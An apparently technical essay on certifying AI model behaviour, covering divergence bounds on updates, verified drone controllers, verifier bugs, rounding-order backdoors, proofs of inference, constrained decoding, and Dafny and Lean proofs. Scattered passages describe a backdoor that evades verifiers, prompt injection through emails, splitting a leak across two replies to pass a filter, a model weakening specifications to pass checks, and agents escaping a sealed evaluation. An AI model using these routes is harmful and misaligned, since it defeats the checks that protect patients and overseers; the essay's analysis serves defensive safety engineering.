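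Even a corrected law would give only a lower bound on the damage, so a company could use it to predict that fine-tuning will weaken refusals, but not to certify that a fine-tuned model still refuses.

### Small differences add up over a response

Suppose the supplier has proved that one version of the chatbot almost never leaks an address, and then releases an update. The KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is only 0.01 nats per token.

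The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so over 500 tokens it reaches 5 nats. Two standard inequalities limit how much a total divergence D can change the probability of any event, such as a leak:

change ≤ √(D/2)  (Pinsker)

change ≤ √(1 − e⁻ᴰ)  (Bretagnolle–Huber)

| Tokens | D | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
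| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.997 |

No probability can change by more than 1, so Pinsker's bound is useless for responses of 200 tokens or more. For a 500-token response, the other bound allows the probability of a leak to rise from 0 to 0.99.

An update with a small divergence per token can greatly change a model's behaviour. Suppose the old version never starts to write an address, while the new one does so with a probability of 1% at each token and otherwise behaves identically. The divergence per token is only −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, but the probability of a leak over 500 tokens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Another update with the same divergence might change only the punctuation. To guarantee through Pinsker's inequality that the probability of a leak over 500 tokens changes by at most 0.001, the supplier would have to keep the divergence below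 4 billionths of a nat per token.

By this standard, safety training also changes the later tokens a lot. Bach and colleagues measured 0.5 nats per token there, so the total reaches Pinsker's limit of 2 nats after four tokens. A certificate for the original model would therefore not carry over to the trained one, even at the positions where training changed it least.

The sum also covers only text that the old version would write. Once the new version produces a token that the old one never would, the 5 nats do not limit what it does next. Training loss is similarly limited because it measures how well the model continues the training text, not how it continues after its own mistakes.

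### Controllers with a verified Lyapunov function

Stability can certify behaviour when the thing that moves is the system in operation. Suppose a drone is x metres above or below its target height. Without control, the error grows by 10% at each time step. A small ReLU network adds a correction of −0.6x, so the next error is

1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x

The Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| halves at every step, so a drone that starts within 1 metre of the target stays within 1 metre and is within a millimetre after ten steps. This is a proof about behaviour because x is the drone's position error. The proof holds whether or not the network's training was stable.

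The proof depends on the physics. If gusts of wind can move the drone by up to 0.1 metres per step, the next error is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. This bound is smaller than |x| only when the drone is more than 0.2 metres from its target. The drone still can't leave the 1-metre range, but the proof now shows only that it will get to within about 0.2 metres of the target.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark from the 2026 verification competition contains 80 problems of this kind about a drone moving in two dimensions. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, one network controls the drone, and another ReLU network with one hidden layer approximates its physics. The training procedure also produces a Lyapunov function V. The whole benchmark network has 275 parameters and six inputs. In each problem, the verifier must prove the stability condition for all states in a ring where V lies between two randomly chosen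 values.

If V falls by at least a fixed amount at every state in the ring, a drone that starts there must eventually reach or pass the inner edge. A proof for a whole region needs rings that cover it and a separate argument for the states closest to the target. The certificate applies to the network that approximates the physics, so to extend it to a real drone, engineers would have to bound the approximation error and include it in the proof, as they do with the wind.

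Another approach, which doesn't use V, calculates every state the drone or car could reach within a given time. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, can do this for a car that has to keep a safe distance. In both approaches, the engineers have to write down the state, the rule that produces the next state, and the set of states that count as safe.

### What a language model would need

For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, and the rule for the next state consists of the network and the sampler. The safe region contains every text without a listed address. Because the sampler is random, the Lyapunov function has to work with averages. Let V give every possible text a number that is never negative, and suppose that

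- V is at least 1 for every text that contains an address, and
- for every other text, the average of V after the next token is no higher than V before it.

Then the probability that the response ever contains an address is at most V(prompt). If V starts at 0.001 and can't rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.001.

If the probability of completing an address were at most one in a million at every token, V could be the number of remaining tokens divided by a million, and a 500-token response would leak an address with a probability of at most 0.0005. But no useful chatbot meets this condition for every text. After "Dr Osei lives at Elm", the token "side" may be very likely. V therefore has to be much higher for such texts, and the proof has to show that the chatbot rarely produces them.

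A second network could learn V, as in the drone benchmark, but a verifier would still have to check the average for every text. With 150,000 possible tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ texts of 500 tokens. The drone has infinitely many states but only six inputs, and bound propagation can cover a whole range of values at once. Nobody has an equivalent way to group texts that excludes the dangerous ones and keeps the bounds tight. Even the attempts to certify GPT-2's next token over a tiny box around one prompt lack a sound proof.

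Patients also add to the conversation. Engineers can assume a maximum size for a gust of wind, but a patient can type anything, so V must not rise for any possible next message. The hospital could define its safe region using its list of addresses, but for a requirement such as "gives no harmful medical advice", it would first need a test that separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

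## What separates a valid certificate from a claim about a deployed system?

Suppose the supplier runs BEAVER on the hospital's chatbot and obtains a certificate that, for the prompt "Where does Dr Osei live?", at temperature 1 and with at most 32 tokens, at least 99.9% of responses pass the oracle. The supplier's brochure shortens this to "The assistant is safe." The certificate may be valid, but the brochure's claim also depends on the verifier's code, the server's arithmetic, the settings in use, the quality of the oracle, what patients type, and what the chatbot can do other than generate text.

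### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they sometimes give wrong answers. At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 penalised answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and 1 from the winner, α,β-CROWN. A tool lost 150 points for either a false certificate or a reported violation without a valid counterexample. The published totals don't separate the two, so NeuralSAT's 94 could include many false certificates or very few. Agate, an unfinished entrant, had 955 penalised answers, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

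False proofs are also harder to catch than false counterexamples. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds an input that refutes it. On the two small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, and ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all known counterexamples, so full marks are weak evidence of soundness. In 2023 another tool, Marabou, also reported proofs for 100% of a vision-transformer benchmark from the same team. According to *SoundnessBench*, that result was unsound because of problems with an external solver.

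The competition credited 204 proofs to SobolBox, whose developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The tool searches for the most extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, then treats the extremes it finds as if they were the true limits.

Planted counterexamples can test a verifier without a rival tool to compare it with. To hide one, *SoundnessBench* trains a network to misclassify one chosen image in the perturbation set while resisting attacks everywhere else. The training keeps the margin of misclassification small, because attacks easily find counterexamples with a large margin. *SoundnessBench* then discards any planted image that a stronger attack can find. The collection has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, mixed with ordinary questions so that developers can't assume every property is false. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which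 are among the best-known tools in the field.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every property in the 2025 version of this benchmark was false. In the 2026 version, five tools agreed on proofs for 14 of the 60 questions. The networks built from 3-SAT problems also have known answers, 50 of each kind. Ladner and colleagues list scoring against known answers as an idea for future competitions.

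### Checking the proof instead of the program

A benchmark can reveal a bug but can't show that none remain. Proving the verifier itself correct would be better, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can write down its proof for a much simpler program, a proof checker, to go through. Take the two-pixel margin from earlier:

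f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4

A counterexample would need f ≤ 0 with both pixels between 0 and 1. The written proof splits on the second ReLU and gives a few multipliers for each case.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, a counterexample needs 2x₂ + 0.4 ≤ 0. Subtracting twice the inequality x₂ ≥ 0 leaves 0.4 ≤ 0, which is false.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ + 0.4 ≤ 0. Subtracting x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 once each again leaves 0.4 ≤ 0.

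The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It can do this without any record of how the verifier found the multipliers. A theorem called the Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if a rounding error has caused a mistake in the verifier's proof, the sums will be wrong and the user will get a warning.

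The proof needs multipliers for every case in the verifier's search, and a hard question can have very many cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that proofs use a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off any optimisation the proof format doesn't support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes the proofs smaller but adds 7–20% to the verifier's running time. There may be no general way to keep proofs short. A false property always has a short counterexample, but if every true property had an equally short proof, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is an open problem, and most experts expect that they are not.

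The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. For this reason, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a second checker, written in Imandra, a language that can also express proofs about programs. The guarantees for this second checker include a proof of the Farkas lemma. Most competition tools don't yet produce proofs that an outsider can check, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal.

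*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees are about to face the same lack of checkable proofs. But the evidence for the hospital's certificate could be simple. The supplier could store every response that BEAVER passed. A checker would recompute each response's probability, run the oracle on it, confirm that no response appears twice, and add up the probabilities. If the total is at least 0.999, the certificate is correct, even if BEAVER's search code has bugs.

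### Proofs use real numbers and computers round

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the same thing happens at 256.

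A verifier may prove in exact arithmetic that a margin is at least 0.0000001, but rounding can still make the deployed network return a negative margin for some permitted image. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited such rounding errors to efficiently find inputs for which two verifiers' guarantees are false.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that most verifiers bound the wrong value. Many carefully account for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the value the network would give in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would require bounding every value the deployed program can return. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't achieve this, because the deployed network would still round.

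To show that the difference matters, they hid a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. One extra neuron adds up constants like those above, and its output depends on the order in which the computer adds them. Further neurons use that output to decide whether to change the label. The classifier normally gets 98.11% of test images right. The table gives its accuracy with one of the backdoors, under two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux:

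| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On a graphics processor, processing ten images at once instead of one switches the backdoor off, even though the parameters and images are the same.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on their sabotaged networks. All ten detected the backdoor in the table but missed two others, one that depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and one that depends on a rare order of addition. The rare-order backdoor was not triggered in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still detect it, since users seldom know which orders their hardware can produce.

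An honest supplier's network has no such neurons, and ordinary rounding will usually matter only for inputs already close to a tie. The result is more worrying for someone who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. If the deployed system always adds in the same order, a verifier can compute interval bounds using the same order, precision and rounding rules, and those bounds will cover the real output. Szász and colleagues prove that if the order can vary, bounds computed in one order can miss outputs that another order produces. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative.

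The 2026 competition changed how it handles rounding in counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that fell outside the perturbation set by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the slightly relaxed one. Under the new rule, the input must meet the specification exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the output. If that output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose none. For example, if the true smallest margin is 0.00005, one tool can score for proving that the margin stays positive and another for reporting a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a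 compromise and acknowledge that the reference program also rounds.

### What rounding does to the 99.9%

Language model servers group prompts that arrive at about the same time. The size of the group can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, so the probabilities behind an answer about Dr Osei can depend slightly on how many other patients are online. This may also be why some of BEAVER's verdicts changed between runs.

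The certificate can still limit failures after small changes to the system if those changes can be bounded. Suppose that, for any preceding text, the server's log-probability for every next token is within δ of the value BEAVER used. The probability of any 32-token response, and therefore the total probability of all the responses that might fail, can then grow by a factor of at most e^(32δ). The limit on failures rises from 0.1% to 0.14% with δ = 0.01, and to 2.5% with δ = 0.1. For a 500-token response, δ = 0.01 would raise the same 0.1% limit to 15%.

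Quantisation makes much larger changes. To save memory, operators often store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so almost every parameter changes. It is safer for the supplier to certify the quantised model itself with BEAVER than to compare the two versions on a few thousand texts and report the largest difference, because the difference could be larger on other texts.

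### Is the hospital running the certified model?

Changing a sampling setting can void the certificate even if the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose that at temperature 1 the chatbot starts its reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.999 and with "Elmside" with probability 0.001, and only "Elmside" leads to a failure. At temperature 2, the probability of "Elmside" rises to 3.1%.

Lowering the temperature can make a model less safe. Suppose 1,998 first tokens each have a probability of 0.0005 and lead to harmless replies, while "Elmside" has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a reply that fails. At temperature 1, 99.9% of replies pass. If the sampler always picks the most probable token, every reply fails. A real chatbot's probabilities wouldn't be spread so evenly, but the certificate doesn't rule out such a distribution.

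The certified prompt includes the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator puts before each conversation. If the hospital's software inserts the date there, the certificate no longer applies once the date changes. Updating the parameters also invalidates it, as does fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. If the supplier releases the parameters publicly, anyone who downloads them can change all of these settings and remove any filter around the model. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified risk figures with a model, and that adopters recompute them for the prompts they will serve.

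Sometimes the verified network is not the deployed one. One set of networks in the 2026 competition predicts where a database has stored a record. The original system uses several networks, and the first selects which of the others to run. Verification tools handle this kind of selection badly, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace them all. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that benchmark, but its proofs about the database index apply only to the replacement.

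### Proofs of inference

The hospital usually can't inspect the supplier's server, so it has to trust that the certified model is the one answering. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In verifiable inference, as Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe it, the statement is

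f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0

where x is the input, ŷ is the output and θ stands for the parameters. The hospital knows x and ŷ, while θ stays secret. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the parameters without showing them. It then attaches a proof to each output, and the hospital checks the proof against the commitment. Checking is usually much cheaper than producing the proof.

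*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses the fraud in which a provider charges for a large model but secretly runs a smaller one to save money. Its system proves a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, about 185 and 279 times faster than two earlier systems. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about four hours.

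A proof of inference doesn't show that the answer is harmless. If the certified model reveals Dr Osei's address in one reply out of 2,000, the supplier can attach a valid proof to that reply too. The proof also has to cover the random draw of each token. If it covers only the probabilities, the supplier could draw several replies and send whichever it prefers, and the 99.9% figure would no longer apply.

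Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind typically work with whole numbers, so the supplier first has to convert the network to that form. If BEAVER also analysed the converted network, this removes the problem with batches, because whole-number sums give the same result in any order. In principle, the supplier could also prove the 99.9% certificate without revealing the parameters, by proving the probability of each passing response on BEAVER's list. For a model the size of GPT-2, a list of 1,000 responses would take about seven hours at 25 seconds each.

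### What the oracle and the prompt leave out

Even if the hospital runs exactly the certified model, a harmful response such as "two doors down from the bakery on Mill Lane" can still pass an oracle that checks only for listed addresses. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Every verifier therefore has to substitute a simpler test for the property people care about.

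The hospital can measure how good its oracle is. If staff read 300 randomly chosen responses that passed and find none that reveals where Dr Osei lives, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passing responses do. Adding the 0.1% that may fail the oracle gives a limit of 1.1% on harmful replies, eleven times the figure in the certificate. More computing time to raise 99.9% to 99.99% would then help little. Reading another 2,700 responses would help far more, because if none of them is harmful either, the limit falls to 0.2%.

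The certificate also covers just one prompt, while the brochure's claim covers everything that patients might ask. Even if the supplier could somehow show a failure rate of one in a million over all ordinary queries, a service that answers a billion queries should expect about 1,000 failures. The supplier might accept that many failures if they were rude replies, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon.

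An attacker searches for prompts that make the chatbot fail instead of asking ordinary queries. If one prompt in a million makes it fail every time, a program that tries 1,000 random prompts a second will find one in about 17 minutes on average. Attack programs that learn from each reply can be much faster. Once somebody publishes a working prompt, thousands of people can copy it.

### Tools, networks and other programs

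So far the chatbot has only produced text. Suppose the hospital now lets it run commands. BEAVER's oracle checks only the response, but the effect of a command also depends on the computer that runs it. Deleting everything in the temporary folder is usually harmless, but it would destroy a patient's scans if someone had saved the only copy there. To certify the effect, the supplier would need to model the file system as well as the neural network.

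Tools also change the input. When the chatbot opens a web page or an email, the text becomes part of its prompt, so anyone who can email the hospital can write part of that prompt. A certificate for the original question doesn't apply to the longer prompt.

Harm can also build up over several steps. A patient could ask for the first half of a house name and then for the second. An oracle that checks one response at a time for "Elmside" would pass both "It starts with Elm" and "It ends with side". An agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, has far more opportunities to cause harm this way, especially if it can exchange messages with other agents.

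A proof about how agents behave inside a sealed test environment assumes that the environment stays sealed, and that assumption can fail too. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before.

### Safety cases

Engineers who work on nuclear plants or railways also have to combine proofs, tests and assumptions, and they often do it with a safety case. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the overall claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine.

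The hospital's overall claim could be: "At most 1.2% of replies to this question reveal where Dr Osei lives." The number comes from 0.14% for responses that fail the oracle, after allowing for rounding, plus 1% for those that pass and are harmful anyway. It carries 95% confidence because of the second part. The case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99.9% of responses pass the oracle | BEAVER's list of passing responses and a separate checker's total | A new prompt, temperature or length limit |
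| The server's probabilities are close enough to BEAVER's | Fixed-point arithmetic, or a proven error bound | New hardware or software, or quantisation |
| The server runs the certified parameters | A proof of inference, or an audit of the supplier | An update or fine-tuning |
| At most 1% of passing responses reveal the address | Staff review of 300 responses | A new way of describing where someone lives |
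| The chatbot can do nothing except reply | A test of its access rights | A new tool |

Only the first row needs a neural network verifier. A wider claim about all questions from all patients would also need evidence about uncertified prompts. That evidence would probably have to come from tests by people trying to break the chatbot.

Writing the case this way makes it easier to see where more work would help. In this example, the 1% from the staff review dominates the total, so the next improvement should be a larger review or a better oracle.

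A safety case can still miss a danger that its writers didn't think of. The table has no row for the patient who asks for the house name in two halves, and the 1.2% doesn't include that risk because each reply was judged separately. The hospital should therefore ask someone other than the supplier to look for flaws in the case, and should reopen it whenever a patient or an attacker finds one.

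## Can a model's outputs be certified when the model cannot?

The hospital has to reopen most of its safety case whenever the supplier changes the model. It could instead leave the network unverified and add an ordinary program that lets through only outputs meeting a fixed rule. A proof about that program holds for every prompt and every network, including one the supplier has updated, compressed or sabotaged. Erase-and-check screens prompts in a similar way, but it relies on a neural filter to recognise harmful ones. Constrained decoding and proof checking decide what passes without a neural network.

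### Masking tokens that break a grammar

A grammar is an exact set of rules for which texts are well formed. Suppose the hospital's chatbot books appointments through software that accepts only JSON objects such as {"minutes": 30}, with a whole number after the colon. JSON is a common format for passing data between programs.

At each step, constrained decoding finds the tokens that could still lead to a well-formed object. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z. Suppose a patient asks for half an hour, and the model has written {"minutes": so far. (For simplicity, "half an hour" is one token here.)

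| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 180 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| "half an hour" | 0.30 | 0 |
| Other text | 0.05 | 0 |

The guarantee has a short proof. An empty response can be extended into a well-formed object, and every permitted token keeps this possible. The decoder permits the end token only when the object is complete, so every response that reaches the end token is well formed. The proof holds for any network parameters, provided that some permitted token always has a probability above zero.

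A length limit weakens the guarantee. If the limit cuts the response off at `{"minutes": 30`, the closing brace is missing and the text is not valid JSON. Free-text fields are riskier because the model can keep writing permitted tokens until it reaches the limit. Either the software has to reject unfinished responses, or the decoder has to mask any token after which the shortest possible ending would no longer fit.

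Masking can also guarantee the hospital that no response to any prompt will contain a listed address, which is impossible with unrestricted sampling. To do this, the decoder blocks every token that would complete a listed address. The check has to compare letters rather than tokens, since the model could write "Elmside" as "Elm" and "side". Like the oracle, it doesn't catch a response that gives directions to the house.

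Well-formed output can also be false. In the table, masking raises the probability of a 180-minute booking from 0.15 to 0.23, because 180 is a valid number. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the same error in a real test, where a user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model produced a valid calendar entry of 180 minutes.

### What masking costs

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the probability of each permitted answer by the value of Z at each step, and Z is never above 1. In the example, the probability of the answer 30 rises from 0.50 to 0.77.

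Under the theorem, an answer is correct only if the software can extract it. A person would also have accepted "half an hour", so accuracy as judged by a human reader falls from 80% to 77%.

The measured loss of accuracy from enforcing an output format varies widely. *The Constraint Tax* tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on short reasoning tasks. Enforcing a format with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were both correct and usable by software fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in JSON that the software could not use.

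*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON from that of enforcing it. Asking changed accuracy by less than six percentage points in either direction. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Large models can lose accuracy too. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement cut the first-try accuracy of a 405-billion-parameter model from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised a weaker model's from 0% to 75%.

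Nguyen and colleagues attribute such losses to differences in prompts and output formats. When they kept both the same across ten open models, masking that also ruled out impossible answers consistently improved accuracy. For example, if the answer had to have four letters, they ruled out answers of any other length.

Ray's calendar test supports them, although Ray blames the enforced format. The model's calendar entries were all valid with or without masking, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without masking to 48.0% with it. If masking had removed only invalid entries, the theorem would rule out this drop. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the order in which the decoder made the model fill in fields.

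Both papers favour letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2025 proof by Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues shows that restricting a model to a finite grammar with no room for reasoning limits what it can compute. Masking can also be slow. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), responses with masking took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as those from a method that only improves the prompt.

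### Programs that carry a proof

A grammar can ensure that a program is well formed, but not that it computes the right thing. For that, the model can write a proof along with the program, and a checker can reject both if the proof fails. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works this way. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The specification says that the result s must equal n(n + 1)/2. The model supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2, where i is the last number added. Dafny then checks three things:

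1. The invariant holds at the start, when i and s are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it, because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
3. The loop stops at i = n, where the invariant is the specification.

The proof covers every n, and a model that guessed the invariant blindly would earn the same certificate as one that understood it.

Models have become good at supplying such steps. DafnyBench consists of 782 verified programs with the invariants and other hints removed, which a model must restore. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a best result of about 68% in the original study and about 89% for the best single model in a later one. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% by returning Dafny's error messages to the model for another attempt.

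The task is harder when the model must also write the program. On 250 competition problems with ready-made specifications, Breen and colleagues' system solved 56.4% within 20 attempts, while GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt. Their system solved 28% of the hardest 50 problems. Results also depend on the language. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 problems. Models initially solved only 27% of the problems in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs.

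A verified program can still be useless in practice. The system solved 75 easy competition problems, but only 32 of those programs passed the competition's original tests. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, which the specifications did not limit.

### Writing the specification

A high verification rate is weak evidence that programs are correct if their specifications barely constrain the results. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran a 2025 method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler translates into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no claim about their results, so for those programs Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as termination.

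A claim can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with the specification "the result is at least 0". A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A better specification would require the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

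In Vempaty and colleagues' system, the model writes the specifications, and every program must come with a proof of a claim that refers to one. Of the verified programs, 11.5% on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. In Breen and colleagues' study, the specifications came with the problems, and none of the recorded failures was a wrong answer. The two studies used different problems, and a program that timed out might also have given a wrong answer, but the comparison suggests that many of the errors in Vempaty and colleagues' system came from the specifications.

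A model can also pass verification by changing the specification. Breen and colleagues' system therefore checks that the original conditions remain and rejects commands that tell Dafny to assume a fact without proof. A second language model looks for subtler changes, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true, but it is not guaranteed to catch them.

Researchers are also trying to automate writing specifications. In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (2025), Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan call translating ordinary language into formal specifications the key challenge. One tool they review converted 71% of the car-industry requirements it was given. They found that models handle single assertions better than full specifications, and in their own experiments an expert checked every specification a model wrote. A proof checker cannot replace that expert, because the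 patient's or customer's wishes are stated only in ordinary language.

### OpenAI's mathematical proofs

Mathematics seems to avoid this problem, since mathematicians already state their claims precisely. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a version of each argument that Lean can check.

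The October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

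Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. It rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument, but if the error is in the statement, it may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although most readers would expect −1.

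Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the claim in the manuscript. This is far less work than checking the proof. The full document for the August results is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The reader also has to know that the proof belongs to that statement. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a blog post about Lean projects, warns against trusting an AI's proof just because it compiles, and recommends keeping the statements in separate files and using independent tools to check the proofs against them. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems likewise uses automatic checks for proofs and careful review for new problem statements.

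### The 4/δ theorem

Systems such as Breen and colleagues' return the checker's errors to the model and try again. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about how long this takes. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants, and completing the proof. The theorem assumes that each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ, and that the model retries the same stage after a failure.

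Let m be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − δ the model is back where it started, so

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ

If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, or 8 when δ = 0.5. If δ is only a lower bound on that probability, 4/δ is an upper bound on the average. The paper also gives (4 − 3δ)/δ for this average, which cannot be right because it gives one attempt for four stages when δ = 1.

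The paper's formula for long delays is wrong too. It bounds the probability of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. With δ = 0.5 the constant is at most 8, so an engineer who accepts one failure in 1,000 runs could set a limit of 13 attempts. But a run needs four successes to finish, and about 46 runs in 1,000 will have fewer than four after 13 attempts.

Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirm the theorem. These trials drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model, so they test only the arithmetic. The paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

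The main question is whether δ stays the same from one attempt to the next. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured the share of still-unsolved problems that each new attempt solved. That share fell exponentially for three older models and was close to zero by the third attempt for GPT-4. In Breen and colleagues' tests, most of the gains on DafnyBench came within five attempts, but progress on the competition problems was steadier.

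Part of this decline occurs because the easy problems drop out first, which would happen even if δ were constant for each problem. This variation between problems is enough to make the formula misleading. Suppose δ is 0.9 for half the problems and 0.1 for the rest. The formula gives 8 expected attempts for the average δ of 0.5, but the expected number across these problems is 22. Dantas and colleagues take their typical values of δ from average success rates, which cannot serve as lower limits for individual problems. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports problems that no model solved even after four rounds of repair. If δ is zero for any problem, the expected number of attempts is infinite.

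If δ falls during a run, the loop may never finish. Suppose δ starts at 0.5 in each stage and halves after every failure. Then the model eventually passes a given stage with probability 0.71, and all four stages with probability 0.26.

The theorem also assumes that the model never returns to an earlier stage. But if the code contains a bug, no proof of its correctness exists, so repeating the last stage cannot succeed and the model has to return to the code. If every failure sent it back to the first stage, the model would need 30 attempts on average with δ = 0.5.

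An accepted proof is still valid despite these problems. A loop that runs out of time costs money, but it returns nothing that could mislead anyone. A weak specification is more dangerous because it lets wrong programs through. Suppose 10% of attempts produce a correct program, 5% produce a wrong one that meets the specification, and the checker rejects the rest. Then a third of the accepted programs are wrong, however many attempts the loop allows.

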